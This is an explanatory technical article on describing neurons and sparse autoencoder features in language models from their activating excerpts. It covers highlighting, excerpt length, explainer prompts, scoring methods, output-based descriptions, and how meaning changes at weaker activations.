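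Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 10, and the strongest token in one excerpt has an activation of 2. If the page scales the colours to each excerpt's own peak, that token looks the same as one with an activation of 10. If it scales them to the feature's maximum, the token is coloured at one-fifth intensity.

Scaling the highlighting to the feature's peak activation is the better default, since it lets the reader compare excerpts. But a weak excerpt may then look almost blank, which makes it hard to see which token the feature fired on. Scaling to each excerpt's own peak makes that token visible but hides the difference between strong and weak firings across excerpts. A page that scales this way should at least print each excerpt's peak activation.

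Even a color scale based on the feature's maximum can mislead readers if that maximum is tiny. A dashboard page hosted by Apollo Research lists a maximum of 0.000, and the individual tokens have activations of around 10⁻¹³, which is probably rounding error. The page still shows 20 top excerpts, including ones about a bed and breakfast and a Formula One race, and a medical journal citation. If the strongest of these were shaded bright orange, a reader could easily mistake the feature for a polysemantic one. The printed maximum is the only quick way to tell that the feature is effectively inactive.

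### How much text to show

The 2023 browser shows nine tokens, the selected one and four on each side. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 excerpts have 17 tokens, and that activation is highest on the middle token in 91.3% of the excerpts for 500 random features. The Gemma excerpts in the same study have 127 tokens, and the highest activation can be on any of them.

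Nine tokens are enough to recognise DNA or Arabic script, but recognising a topic may take many more. *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows five excerpts for a feature labelled "Brain sciences". One is about someone who managed to buy a book "from the 1960s" again, and it doesn't mention brains. Brain science presumably came up in text outside the excerpt. A reader who saw five excerpts like this one would probably label the feature "books".

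Centring every excerpt on its peak activation makes the highlighted tokens easy to compare, but it hides where they were in the original context. This makes positional features hard to recognise. They fire at a particular distance from the start regardless of the text, so their centred excerpts would look unrelated. EleutherAI found that such features make up less than 0.1% of any layer in GPT-2, so printing the position of each peak would help only occasionally, though it would take almost no effort. Centring can also distort test scores, because a scorer may be able to guess the right answer from the position of the highlighted tokens.

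Some researchers cut everything after the peak token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses that token and up to 32 tokens before it. The later text could not have caused the activation, but the next word is sometimes the best clue to what a feature does. This crop would have hidden the pattern for the OLMo-7B neuron whose excerpts often continue with "again".

### Word fragments, line breaks and band sizes

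A page can show the pieces of a word, called tokens, separately or join them. Apollo Research's page puts a space between all tokens, so the name of the bed and breakfast appears as "Hart z ell House". This shows the token boundaries accurately but is tiring to read.

Joining tokens into whole words makes the text easier to read but can hide what the feature responds to. Bloom shows a GPT-2 feature that fires on "c" when the tokenizer has split it from the rest of a word. If the page coloured whole words, the reader would see unrelated words that start with c. The page would also need a rule for colouring words whose tokens have different activations. If a word's two tokens have activations of 0 and 8, the page could colour the word by the maximum, 8, or the mean, 4.

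In non-Latin scripts, a single character can be split into several tokens. The Arabic letter ث becomes two tokens in Bricken and colleagues' model, and their Arabic feature typically fires only on the second. Another feature fires on the first, so someone looking at the separate tokens might wrongly conclude that the Arabic feature misses half of the script. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses a simplified tokenizer, partly to protect details of a commercial model, so the highlighted pieces in its excerpts may not match the model's own tokens exactly.

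Spaces and line breaks cause a similar problem, because a highlighted line break can be invisible. Neuronpedia lets the reader show or hide line breaks and switch between raw and formatted tokens. When a feature fires on whitespace, *SAEVerbalizer* replaces the whitespace with a written label.

When a display includes excerpts from lower bands, the most useful number to add is the share of tokens in each band. Apollo Research's page shows five excerpts from each of four bands, which contain 0.092%, 43.573%, 56.073% and 0.262% of the tokens. Without these percentages, a reader would naturally give the first band as much weight as the third, which contains about 600 times as many tokens.

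### What highlighting shows and what it leaves out

Suppose all of a feature's top excerpts are recipes. If only "cups" is highlighted in each, the feature probably responds to that word or to units of measurement. If nearly every token is highlighted, it more likely responds to the topic. If the highlighted token is always the first one on a new line, the feature may respond to layout rather than food.

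It can be hard to tell whether a feature responds to a word or a topic, even when the token with the highest activation is marked. For one Gemma 2 2B feature, Neuronpedia shows the excerpt "study population was non-consecutively included" with two descriptions from different models, "con" and "science/tech". Both models were given the token with the highest activation, so the second could have identified the word fragment. A reader who saw only the unmarked excerpt would have had little reason to think of "con".

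Shading marks where a feature fires, but the cause may be earlier in the text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature for functions that add numbers. It fires on the name "bar" when the code has defined "bar" as addition, but not when the code has defined it as multiplication. The definition determines whether the feature fires, but it may not be shaded itself. If the excerpt is cropped to leave out the definition, the feature will seem to respond to the word "bar" itself.

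A reader can check whether a token alone activates a feature by changing the text before it. EleutherAI put tokens that activate a feature among 19 random tokens and measured how often the feature still fired. If it nearly always does, the token alone is enough. Readers can run a smaller version of this test on Neuronpedia, where each feature's page computes its activations on text they type in. Testing a few edited excerpts is often more informative than reading another twenty from the corpus.

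### Text formats for model readers

When a language model reads the excerpts, researchers usually have to turn the colours into text. Here are four ways to write the invented excerpt "Add two cups of flour", with activations of 0, 3, 10, 4 and 6:

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| List of tokens and numbers | Add 0, two 3, cups 10, of 4, flour 6, each on its own line |
| Marks around all firing tokens | Add «two cups of flour» |
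| Marks from 60% of the excerpt's peak | Add two «cups» of «flour» |
| Numbers after strong tokens | Add two cups (10) of flour (6) |

Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first format, which keeps the activation of every token but breaks up the sentence and takes far more room. Bricken and colleagues followed them in converting activations to whole numbers from 0 to 9. If activations are rounded to the nearest number, anything below about 6% of the maximum becomes 0 and looks the same as no activation. Their prompts to Claude also included each excerpt's band and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most.

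EleutherAI switched to running text with marks around the firing tokens, which reads like normal prose and allows much shorter prompts. Testing a description on five excerpts took about 780 prompt tokens with marked or plain text, compared with about 24,000 when the model had to predict an activation for every token. Part of the difference came from needing fewer worked examples in the prompt.

Marks don't show how strong each activation is, and a threshold also hides the weaker ones. SAEVerbalizer marks stretches of text that reach at least 60% of the excerpt's own peak, with a separate mark for the peak token. As with colours scaled to each excerpt, a peak of 2 gets the same marks as a peak of 10. EleutherAI tried adding the activation values after each excerpt, which restores the difference. But extra information, including these values and the promoted tokens, didn't significantly improve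 the descriptions' scores. The model writing the descriptions tended to focus on irrelevant details and produce something vague. EleutherAI suspected that the model's size and compression were part of the cause, so a stronger model might make better use of the values.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* uses a compromise close to the last row of the table when a model compares two descriptions. The text is continuous, and only tokens with high activations have their values in brackets. The model can see that "cups" has a higher activation than "flour", but it can't tell a weak activation from none.

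*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows its excerpts without marking any tokens. Its SAEs assign one activation to a whole context of 128 tokens, so there are no separate token activations to show. The model that writes the descriptions is told to look for a shared topic, style or purpose, and not for a trigger token. That instruction suits these features, but for an ordinary feature that fires only on "cups", it would probably produce the description "recipes".

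## How a description is drawn from the excerpts

A person or a model reads the excerpts and describes what they have in common. This mostly means making a guess and then correcting it, and the hard part is deciding how broad the description should be.

### Reading excerpts by hand

Suppose these four invented excerpts are the ones that activate a feature most strongly. In each one, the feature fires only on the marked token, and the number in brackets is its activation.

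- at the gate we learned our flight was «cancelled» (10)
- the 7:15 train is «cancelled» again (9)
- no ferry today, all sailings «cancelled» (9)
- stuck in Leeds with the last coach «cancelled» (8)

A reader would usually start with the marked tokens alone. Here they are all the same word, so the word itself is the obvious first guess. Next comes the text before the mark. All four excerpts mention transport there, which suggests a narrower description. The reader might also notice that all four are about trips that went wrong. So at least three descriptions fit every excerpt, but they make different predictions about new text:

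| New text | "cancelled" after a mention of transport | "cancelled" anywhere | Disruption to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| she phoned the gym and cancelled | silent | fires | silent |
| our flight left six hours late | silent | silent | fires |

If the feature activates on neither text, the narrowest description still fits. If it activates on both, all three descriptions are wrong, and the feature may respond to changed plans in general.

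A reader who has only the list must look further down it for exceptions. If the fifteenth excerpt is "the concert is «cancelled»", the feature fires without any mention of transport, so the narrowest description has to be widened. If another excerpt is "after a long delay the train was «cancelled»", with "delay" unmarked, that counts against "disruption to travel", because the feature does not fire on a word that fits the description well.

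It is easier to discover that a description is too narrow than that it is too broad. The feature fires strongly somewhere in every excerpt, so each excerpt is a chance to find a case the description doesn't cover. Only the unmarked tokens can show that the description is too broad, and a nine-token excerpt has few of those.

Real descriptions differ in the same way. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini each described one GPT-2 feature using the same prompt format. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "explanations or statements made by individuals", while GPT-4o mini wrote that the feature fires on the word "explained". For another feature, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "phrases related to rewriting or revision", while GPT-4o mini gave the word "rewrite" and its variations. Both features come from early layers, where features for single words are plausible, but choosing between "explained" and "statements"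 still requires testing the first feature on sentences with "said" and "claimed".

### Giving the excerpts to GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave this job to GPT-4. Another team later reused their code and described the procedure: Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, it goes as follows:

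1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, taken from the model's training data, through the model.
2. Keep the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token.
3. Write each excerpt as a list, with one token per line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation.
4. Put a few worked examples, in which excerpts from other neurons already have descriptions, in front of the list.
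5. Have GPT-4 write a short description of what the neuron responds to.

GPT-4 based each description on 320 of the 3.84 million tokens. According to the paper's list of contributions, Leo Gao was the first on the team to notice that the descriptions were too broad. Overly broad descriptions are to be expected when GPT-4 is shown only strongly activating excerpts.

The team also tried a revision step to address this problem. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, they asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description based on the results. For example, if the draft were "disruption to travel" and the neuron did not activate on GPT-4's sentence about a late flight, GPT-4 might narrow the description to cancellations. OpenAI reports that revision improved the scores.

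Revision works as a contrast because GPT-4 chooses texts close to the description. Adding random excerpts to the prompt would be a weaker contrast, because they fit hardly any description one might propose. A hard negative such as the sentence about the gym can help the explainer choose between "cancelled" and "disruption to travel", but a random excerpt about gardening can't, because it fits neither.

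OpenAI found that average scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit, found the descriptions unfaithful even for neurons with very high scores. By October 2024, Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned a model with only 8 billion parameters to write descriptions about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. For each neuron, their method produces several candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the activations, which gives the explainer more than one chance to make the description as broad as it should be.

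### Changing the prompt

The original prompt takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Lee and colleagues tested four simpler formats, counting a token as strongly activating if it was in the top 10%. The scores below are for randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL and measure the correlation between the real activations and those a model predicts from the description.

| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score with GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score with GPT-4 as explainer |
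|---|---|---|---|
| Every token with its activation (original) | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Plain text, then a list of strong tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Text with brackets around strong tokens | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Brackets and a list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Brackets and a list with activations | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

With GPT-3.5, all four new formats did significantly better than the original. With GPT-4, the differences were not significant. Five of the authors also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. They didn't use crowdworkers because they thought the judgments took too much expertise. With GPT-3.5, the average rating rose from 3.49 for the original format to 4.31 for plain text with a list. With GPT-4, it rose from 4.37 to 4.40.

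Adding activation values to the brackets and list made GPT-3.5's scores worse, which fits EleutherAI's later experience with extra information in the prompt. Today's explainers are far stronger than either of these models, so cost is probably the main reason to prefer a simple format now. Changing the format also did little to make the neurons easier to describe. Even the best scores in the table are about 0.12, while a perfect prediction would score 1.

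### Strong and weak excerpts

The choice of excerpts affects the description more directly. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 excerpts per feature and compared three ways of choosing them. Top excerpts alone led to narrow descriptions that were accurate about those excerpts but missed the rest of the activation range. Decile samples led to broad descriptions that sometimes captured no meaningful pattern. Random samples of the feature's firings led to descriptions that covered more of its behaviour but sometimes described the strongest excerpts less well.

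Bills and colleagues found descriptions from top excerpts too broad, while Paulo and colleagues found them too narrow. A single description can be both. "Cancelled transport" is too broad if the feature doesn't fire on cancelled taxis, and too narrow if it fires weakly on cancelled concerts. Adding excerpts from the weaker part of the activation range can fix only the second problem.

Quantile sampling draws mostly on excerpts where the feature fires only weakly. If some of those firings are noise, an explainer that tries to cover all of them will have to write a vaguer description.

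A feature that Paulo and colleagues use to illustrate their method shows this vagueness. It fires on phrases about going back, including "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression". The model's description mentions returns and reversals, but also directional movement and any "shift in position, state, or context". A person who read the same phrases would probably have stopped at "going back", which gives much more specific predictions about when the feature fires but might miss some of its weaker firings.

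The number of excerpts seems to matter less than where in the activation range they come from. Paulo and colleagues' software uses 40 by default, but De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* that its developers found little difference between 10 and 60.

### Generated texts instead of corpus excerpts

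If excerpts that strongly activate a direction are informative, texts that activate it even more strongly might be better. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model they were studying, to write such texts, so that they weren't limited to excerpts from a corpus. They rewarded the copy according to how closely the activations at some token of its text pointed in the chosen direction.

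They tried it on 512 of the roughly 131,000 features in an SAE. When the writer produced eight texts for a feature, at least one activated it 89% of the time. The best of the eight activated the feature more strongly than anything in a 10-million-token corpus 31% of the time.

They then had Claude Sonnet 5 describe each feature twice. It wrote one description from the 16 strongest windows in the corpus, with at most one per document, and the other from the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts. To compare the descriptions, they had the same model use each one to sort held-out corpus windows by whether the feature fires or is silent. In half of the silent windows, the feature had come close to firing.

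| | Corpus windows | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Firing windows accepted | 71% | 38% |
| Silent windows rejected | 91% | 99% |
| Average of the two | 0.810 | 0.680 |

The generated texts led to worse descriptions. These descriptions rarely matched text on which the feature did not fire, but they missed most of the text on which it fired, whether weakly or strongly.

One feature, for example, responds to reports of scientific findings. The four generated texts that activate it most strongly are nearly the same sentence, about an analysis that identified numerous known compounds or something similar. Three of them activate the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus. Claude used these texts to describe a template about analyses that find "known and novel compounds", and this description scored 0.62. The corpus windows mention disease genes, a cancer drug and new genetic variants.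 Claude's description based on those windows was about scientific discovery in general, and it scored 0.88.

Picking a more varied set of 16 texts from the same 64 raised the average score only from 0.680 to about 0.69. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that all 64 tend to show the same aspect of the feature, in which case no selection from them would help much.

Corpus excerpts can also make a description too narrow. Another feature fires on "perpetuate", and the corpus excerpts that activate it most strongly are about people perpetuating stereotypes or conflicts. Claude's description from these excerpts included the word but added that it usually appears in contexts about negative conditions or inequality. The generated texts were about earthquakes and future generations, and the description based on them scored 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the one based on corpus excerpts. People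 mostly write "perpetuate" about bad things, so the negative contexts may reflect how people use the word more than what the feature responds to. However, De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose this feature as a best case for generated text.

The comparison also favours the corpus in two ways. The test windows came from a corpus, and Claude read about 1,021 tokens of corpus text per feature, compared with 545 tokens of generated text. This difference in length could explain some of the gap. Claude also refused to describe more features when given generated texts, but this can't explain the gap, which was about as large on the features it described from both kinds of text. The result still counts against the idea that more extreme examples automatically make a feature easier to describe. Generated texts seem more useful as an addition to corpus excerpts, especially for checking whether a topic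 like inequality belongs in the description.

### Neurons that need several descriptions

Some neurons need more than the one description we have assumed so far. For a neuron that fires on both citations and Korean text, a single description will either leave one out or become as vague as "formal or foreign text".

The natural solution is to sort the excerpts into groups and describe each group separately. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, do something similar, but they sort the parts of a draft description instead of the excerpts themselves:

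1. A language model reads the strongest excerpts and writes a long draft that includes every plausible pattern.
2. A model splits the draft into conditions simple enough to test one at a time, such as "fires on Korean text".
3. An embedding model turns each condition into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings.
4. For each group, a model takes one description and rewrites it repeatedly. Each time, it sees the earlier versions and how well each one predicted the neuron's activations.

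Sorting conditions removes duplicates. "Fires on Korean" and "fires on Hangul characters" should end up in the same group even if they came from different excerpts. But if the draft misses a pattern, the later steps can't recover it. Sorting the excerpts first would at least keep the unexplained ones visible.

In the layers they tested, Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised their scores by about 0.05 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. In layer 5 of Llama, for instance, the average correlation rose from 0.453 to 0.508. Most of the improvement came within five rounds.

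These gains are evidence that feedback improves the wording, but not that the groups are right, because the version without rewriting used the same groups. The number of meanings also depends on how finely the models split the draft. Liu and colleagues describe one neuron with separate groups for causes and for prepositions. If it fires on "because of" and "due to", the two groups could be separate meanings or parts of the same one.

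Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, avoid part of this problem by grouping a neuron's firings by what the neuron does in the network. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same group if the neuron plays the same part in both. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they found that most neurons have either a single group or one group that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The study used a different model and a different definition from NeuronScope's, so the counts aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that some of the polysemanticity readers see in top excerpts comes from looking only at inputs.

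### From what activates a feature to what it does

The last of the five assumptions in the first section was that we can tell what a feature does from what makes it fire. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. The feature's top excerpts are about competition, including "a full out bidding war" and a passage about Amazon winning a game. An explainer given only these excerpts described the feature as relating to bidding and offers in a competitive context. But the tokens that the feature promotes most are "war" and its equivalents in other languages. The two lists together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature makes the model more likely to use the word "war" for business or social conflicts, as in "trade war" or "culture wars".

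To describe outputs, they tried two sources of promoted tokens. The first is the kind of ranking that dashboards show, and the explainer gets the 50 tokens at each end. The second sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. The second method takes more computation but includes the effects of later layers.

They tested the descriptions on the input side and on the output side:

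- For inputs, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation.
- For outputs, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote continuations of prompts like "I think that", and did the same with two randomly chosen features. Gemini then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

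The input test is lenient because one strongly activating sentence out of five can be enough to pass. The output test is closer to what people need to steer a model.

They ran these tests on SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and on neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Descriptions based on top excerpts did better on the input test, and descriptions based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by up to 15–30%. Descriptions that combined the sources generally did best on both tests, and for Gemma-2 they beat the best single source by 6–10% on each. The exception was the input test for the Llama neurons, where Choi and colleagues' descriptions scored highest by a small margin. This makes sense because their method selects descriptions for how well they predict activations.

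The simplest way to combine the separate descriptions was to put them next to each other. Asking a model to merge them into one smooth summary gave consistently worse results. It may be better to accept a clumsy description like "fires on bidding; promotes 'war'" than to ask for one elegant phrase.

These results look more favourable to promoted tokens than EleutherAI's, where adding them to the prompt made no significant difference. This could be partly because scores based only on a feature's inputs don't measure how well an explanation describes its outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used descriptions of outputs to find texts that activate supposedly dead SAE features in Gemma-2. A feature with no excerpts still has a direction, so researchers can use its promoted tokens to choose texts to try.

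For some features, the output is much easier to describe than the input. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple property in common except that a word about reputation is likely to come next. An explainer would have to work out everything that leads the model to predict such a word in order to describe these texts by their content.

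Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show the same problem in a single neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron helps the model produce "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since password cracking and the New Testament have little to do with each other, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

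The automated description of this neuron, from Choi and colleagues' collection, doesn't mention John. The omission isn't necessarily a mistake, because the collection describes when neurons activate, and the name may not appear until after the activation. But someone searching the descriptions for neurons involved in writing "John" would miss this one.

The output stays the same because an MLP neuron can add only one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The John neuron's large activations are all negative, so they add the reverse of its output vector, and this reversed vector promotes "John". Anyone who read the tokens promoted by the original vector without checking the activation's sign would therefore find the tokens that these activations suppress.

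We can't judge from one striking neuron how often descriptions leave out the output. Shone and Dunlap found more broadly that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If that holds up, adding a neuron's output to its description should often be simpler than finding a phrase that covers all its inputs. In their applied work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they choose neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and the neurons' outputs.

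Natural language autoencoders, introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, describe an activation vector in words without using excerpts. One model writes the description, and training rewards it when another model can reconstruct the vector from those words. The descriptions usually get the theme of the text right, but they can include plainly false details about it.

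## What weaker activations show

Anyone who describes a feature from its top excerpts assumes that its weaker firings mean the same thing. Most firings are weak, so if the assumption is wrong, the description is wrong for most of the text that activates the feature. Researchers have checked this by sorting firings by strength and judging how well the description fits at each level. It usually fits weaker firings less well. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because the model may depend mainly on the strong firings.

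### Scoring the range band by band

Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top excerpts and show their other meanings only at weaker activations. They designed their main test of interpretability around this problem, dividing the activation range of each feature or neuron into 11 bands of equal width, from zero to the maximum, and scoring the bands separately. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, worked blind and scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, an average of about 2.5 bands each.

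He first formed an interpretation of the unit from its excerpts at all levels and from the tokens it promotes. Then he gave points for five things:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the highlighted tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, does the size of their effect separate them from those that do? | 0–1 |
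| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 and not 15, because a unit whose promoted tokens all fit cannot earn the point for separation.

The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered features quite interpretable above a score of 8, though they call this cutoff very subjective.

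The total score is a fairly rough measure of how well weak excerpts fit. Only the five points for highlighted tokens depend directly on the band's own excerpts, so a band in which nothing fits could in principle still score 9 if everything else about the feature is clear. A score of 12 is better evidence of fit because it is only two points below the maximum, so the highlighted tokens must have received at least three of their five points.

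Because the bands have equal width, the median over all of them would barely change if the lowest band of every feature were nonsense, even though that band might contain most of the firings. Bricken and colleagues did find that weaker activations were less consistent with the interpretation than stronger ones.

Features differ in how quickly their descriptions stop fitting as activations weaken. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted features into five groups by their accuracy on an interpretability test. The most accurate group stayed accurate from the strongest excerpts to the weakest, while accuracy dropped more sharply in the other groups. This is partly built into the grouping, since a feature that scores badly on its weak excerpts will rarely score high overall. Still, it shows that some features have descriptions that hold over the whole range, though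 we can't identify those features from a list of top excerpts.

### Features that a computer can check

Few people will read thousands of weak excerpts, so Bricken and colleagues also studied several features whose presumed meaning software can recognise. One of them responds to Arabic script, whose characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. For a string s, they estimated

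log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

This is positive when the string is more probable in Arabic-script text than in the corpus as a whole.

Among the tokens on which the feature fires, 81% are in Arabic script. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. A list of top excerpts would come from the upper end, so it would not show that most of the weakest activations are on tokens outside Arabic script.

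The 25% figure is far above chance, since only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script. Even when the feature fires at its weakest, the token is about 190 times as likely as usual to be in Arabic script. But someone who guessed "Arabic" from a single weak firing would still be wrong three times out of four. A description like "Arabic script" leaves out both of these useful facts.

Some of the apparent errors come from the test. For example, it counts punctuation as non-Arabic because other scripts use the same characters. The test for a Hebrew feature had a similar problem with spaces and punctuation, which affected even strong activations. But the Hebrew feature also activated weakly on text that really wasn't Hebrew, especially text in other languages with their own scripts.

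A faulty test made the DNA feature look much less specific at low activations than it is. All ten random excerpts with activations above 6 were DNA sequences, but many with weaker activations failed the test, which looked for unbroken strings of A, T, C and G. The space in "TGG AGT", for example, was enough to make the test fail. When Bricken and colleagues examined a sample of the cases where the feature and the test disagreed, the feature was indicating DNA in all but two.

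### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Most features have no such simple test. For more abstract ones, *Scaling Monosemanticity* used a model as the judge. Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 excerpts that activated a feature and rated how well the proposed description fitted each one:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole excerpt.
- 1: it is related only vaguely, or to text away from the highlighted token.
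- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

The researchers did this for four features from Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen because their meanings seemed straightforward. All four became less specific as activation fell. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, but weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Another, for transit infrastructure, fires strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, but weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

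*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, objects to naming the feature after the bridge. By the paper's ratings, the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits only very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total, estimated by eye from the published graph. The post compares this to naming water "the drowning liquid" because people sometimes drown in it.

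Under Claude 3 Opus's instructions, a vague connection was enough for a rating of 1. If the median rating is zero, half or more of the weak firings apparently lacked even that, so weak firings can't mostly be about other San Francisco landmarks, unless Claude 3 Opus was stricter than its instructions.

Steering doesn't answer the objection, because it confirms only what high activations mean. When researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum, Claude talks about the bridge, but this doesn't show what the feature means in text where it reaches a twentieth of its maximum.

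The objection matters most for people who want to use features as alarms. Suppose a company wants to stop an AI system whenever a "code error" feature fires. If most of that feature's firings have nothing to do with errors, most of the alarms will be false. Raising the activation threshold would remove many of them, but errors that activate the feature only weakly would no longer trigger the alarm.

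*Scaling Monosemanticity* is less concerned about weak activations. Very weak ones are probably not very meaningful, and rounding them to zero can make features more specific without greatly increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. The largest activations also have the most effect on the model's behaviour, so interpreting them correctly matters more. Bricken and colleagues had made the same argument about the Arabic feature.

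### Counting firings and weighing them

Both sides can be right about the same feature. Suppose an invented feature fires 10,000 times, and its description fits all the strong firings, 60% of the moderate ones and 10% of the weak ones:

| | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings | 50 | 950 | 9,000 |
| Average activation | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| On topic | 50 | 570 | 900 |
| Share of all firings | 0.5% | 9.5% | 90% |
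| Share of total activation | 3% | 29% | 68% |

The top 20 excerpts would all be on topic, but only 1,520 of the 10,000 firings (15%) are. A commenter on the blog post suggested weighting each firing by its activation, as Bricken and colleagues do in one of their histograms. With that weighting, the on-topic firings account for 27% of the total activation (3,630 of 13,250).

A steeper weighting would favour the description more. We could weight each firing by the square of its size, f², because removing it from an SAE's reconstruction moves the result by a distance f, and the training objective uses squared distances. If we assume that every firing in a group has the group's average size, this raises the on-topic share to 50%, which is more than three times the share by count but still half the share a reader would infer from the top excerpts.

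A single strong firing matters more than a single weak one, since it has nine times the activation here. But there are 180 times as many weak firings, so their total activation is 20 times that of the strong ones. Whether the weak firings matter overall depends on whether their effects add up or mostly disappear in later layers.

The same numbers show that an alarm based on the feature trades false alarms against missed firings. If the alarm goes off whenever the activation is above 2, and the three groups don't overlap, 620 of its 1,000 alarms are correct, but it misses 59% of on-topic firings (900). With a threshold of 7, every alarm is correct, but it misses 97% of on-topic firings. Anyone who plans to use a feature this way should look at excerpts around the threshold, which may be far below the top activations.

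The same data can also give different results depending on how "strong" is defined. In this example, the top 10% of firings would include all the moderate ones, and 62% of that sample would be on topic. A sample of everything above half the maximum might include only the 50 strong ones, and would then be 100% on topic.

### How much the model depends on strong activations

In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, larger activations probably have larger effects, because a feature's direct effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. An activation of 8 therefore has about four times the direct effect of an activation of 2. Removing the Arabic feature also changed the model's predictions more when its activation was near its maximum than when it was at about half of that.

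The argument is weaker in larger models because later layers can use a feature nonlinearly. For example, a later neuron might activate once the feature's activation passes 1 but not respond to any further increase. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the claim relies on conjectures and heuristic arguments when applied to such models.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effects directly in an image network, ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in a standard validation set of 50,000. (Loss measures how wrong the predictions are.) They averaged the two changes, after scaling, to get the neuron's impact I(x) on image x. If the images are ranked by activation, the share of the impact that comes from the top fraction β is

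TI(β) = sum of |I(x)| over the top fraction β ÷ sum of |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. These are the averages they found:

| Top images counted | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
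| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about eight times the impact of an average image, so strong activations matter more. But the top 100 images account for only 1.5% of the total impact, and the top 10% account for less than a third. In early layers, all images matter almost equally.

Images that activate a neuron less strongly can also show a different subject from the top images. One neuron responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responds to birds throughout the range, but to different kinds at different levels. A description based only on the top images would miss the first neuron's response to dog-like animals, but would merely be too narrow for the second.

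Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, the description "3 × snow + 1 × dog" predicts an activation of 3 for a picture of snow and 1 for a picture of a dog. Their method chooses up to ten concepts and fits the weights to the whole range of activations. When they replaced neurons' real activations with predicted ones, predictions from their descriptions preserved the network's behaviour more than three times as well as predictions from earlier methods' descriptions. A weighted sum is less convenient than a name, but readers can learn from it what to expect from a moderate activation.

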